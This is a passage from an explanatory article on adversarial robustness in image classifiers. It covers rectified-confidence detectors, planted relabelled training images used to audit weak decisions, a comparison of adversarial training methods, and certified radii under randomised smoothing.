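The rectified confidence is then above ½ for every correct prediction and below ½ for every wrong one. For example, if ξ = 0.4, the estimate can be off by up to 0.2 and the confidence must be above 0.625. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.7 has a true ratio of 1, so its rectified confidence is at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a prediction with the same confidence is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most 0.3, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

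This depends on the estimate staying accurate on the altered input. As ξ approaches 1, so does the required confidence, and almost no prediction qualifies. An attacker who knows about the second score can try to distort it along with the prediction. Pang and colleagues argue that this is harder than fooling the classifier alone, and report that their method improved accuracy on accepted predictions even under attacks designed to evade it. However, Ngnawé and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. A second score can make tampering harder, but it is unlikely to solve the problem while robust classification remains unsolved.

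### Averages that hide the weakest cases

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest decisions can be changed. Jung and Szyller exposed some of these decisions by planting relabelled images in the training data. In a network with standard adversarial training, the planted images hardly affected robust accuracy, which was 49.4% without them and 51.3% with them. But for 61% of the planted images that the network had learned, a change of 4/255, half the usual limit, restored the original class.

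The audit also revealed differences between training methods that score similarly on the usual measure. The table shows results with 1% of the training images relabelled and attacks of up to 8/255. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks on ordinary images | Planted images restored |
|---|---|---|---|
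| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The relabelling itself probably accounts for part of this fragility. When Jung and Szyller planted random images in a TRADES network instead of images selected for being near the boundary, attacks restored 53.9% of those the network had learned, still well above the 39.2% success rate on ordinary images. The network had learned the new labels for only 23% of the random images, compared with 98% of the selected ones, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

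Robustness guarantees can vary just as much between images. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for planted ones. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, but the average for ordinary images is a poor guide to how well a particular image is protected.

Jung and Szyller don't report the planted images' logit margins, so their study doesn't show whether a margin flag would catch them. But a flag's catch rate is also an average. The 5% of brittle inputs it misses could be spread evenly across groups, or they could be all the brittle inputs from one hospital. To find out, the user has to attack a separate sample from each group, as with differences between classes.
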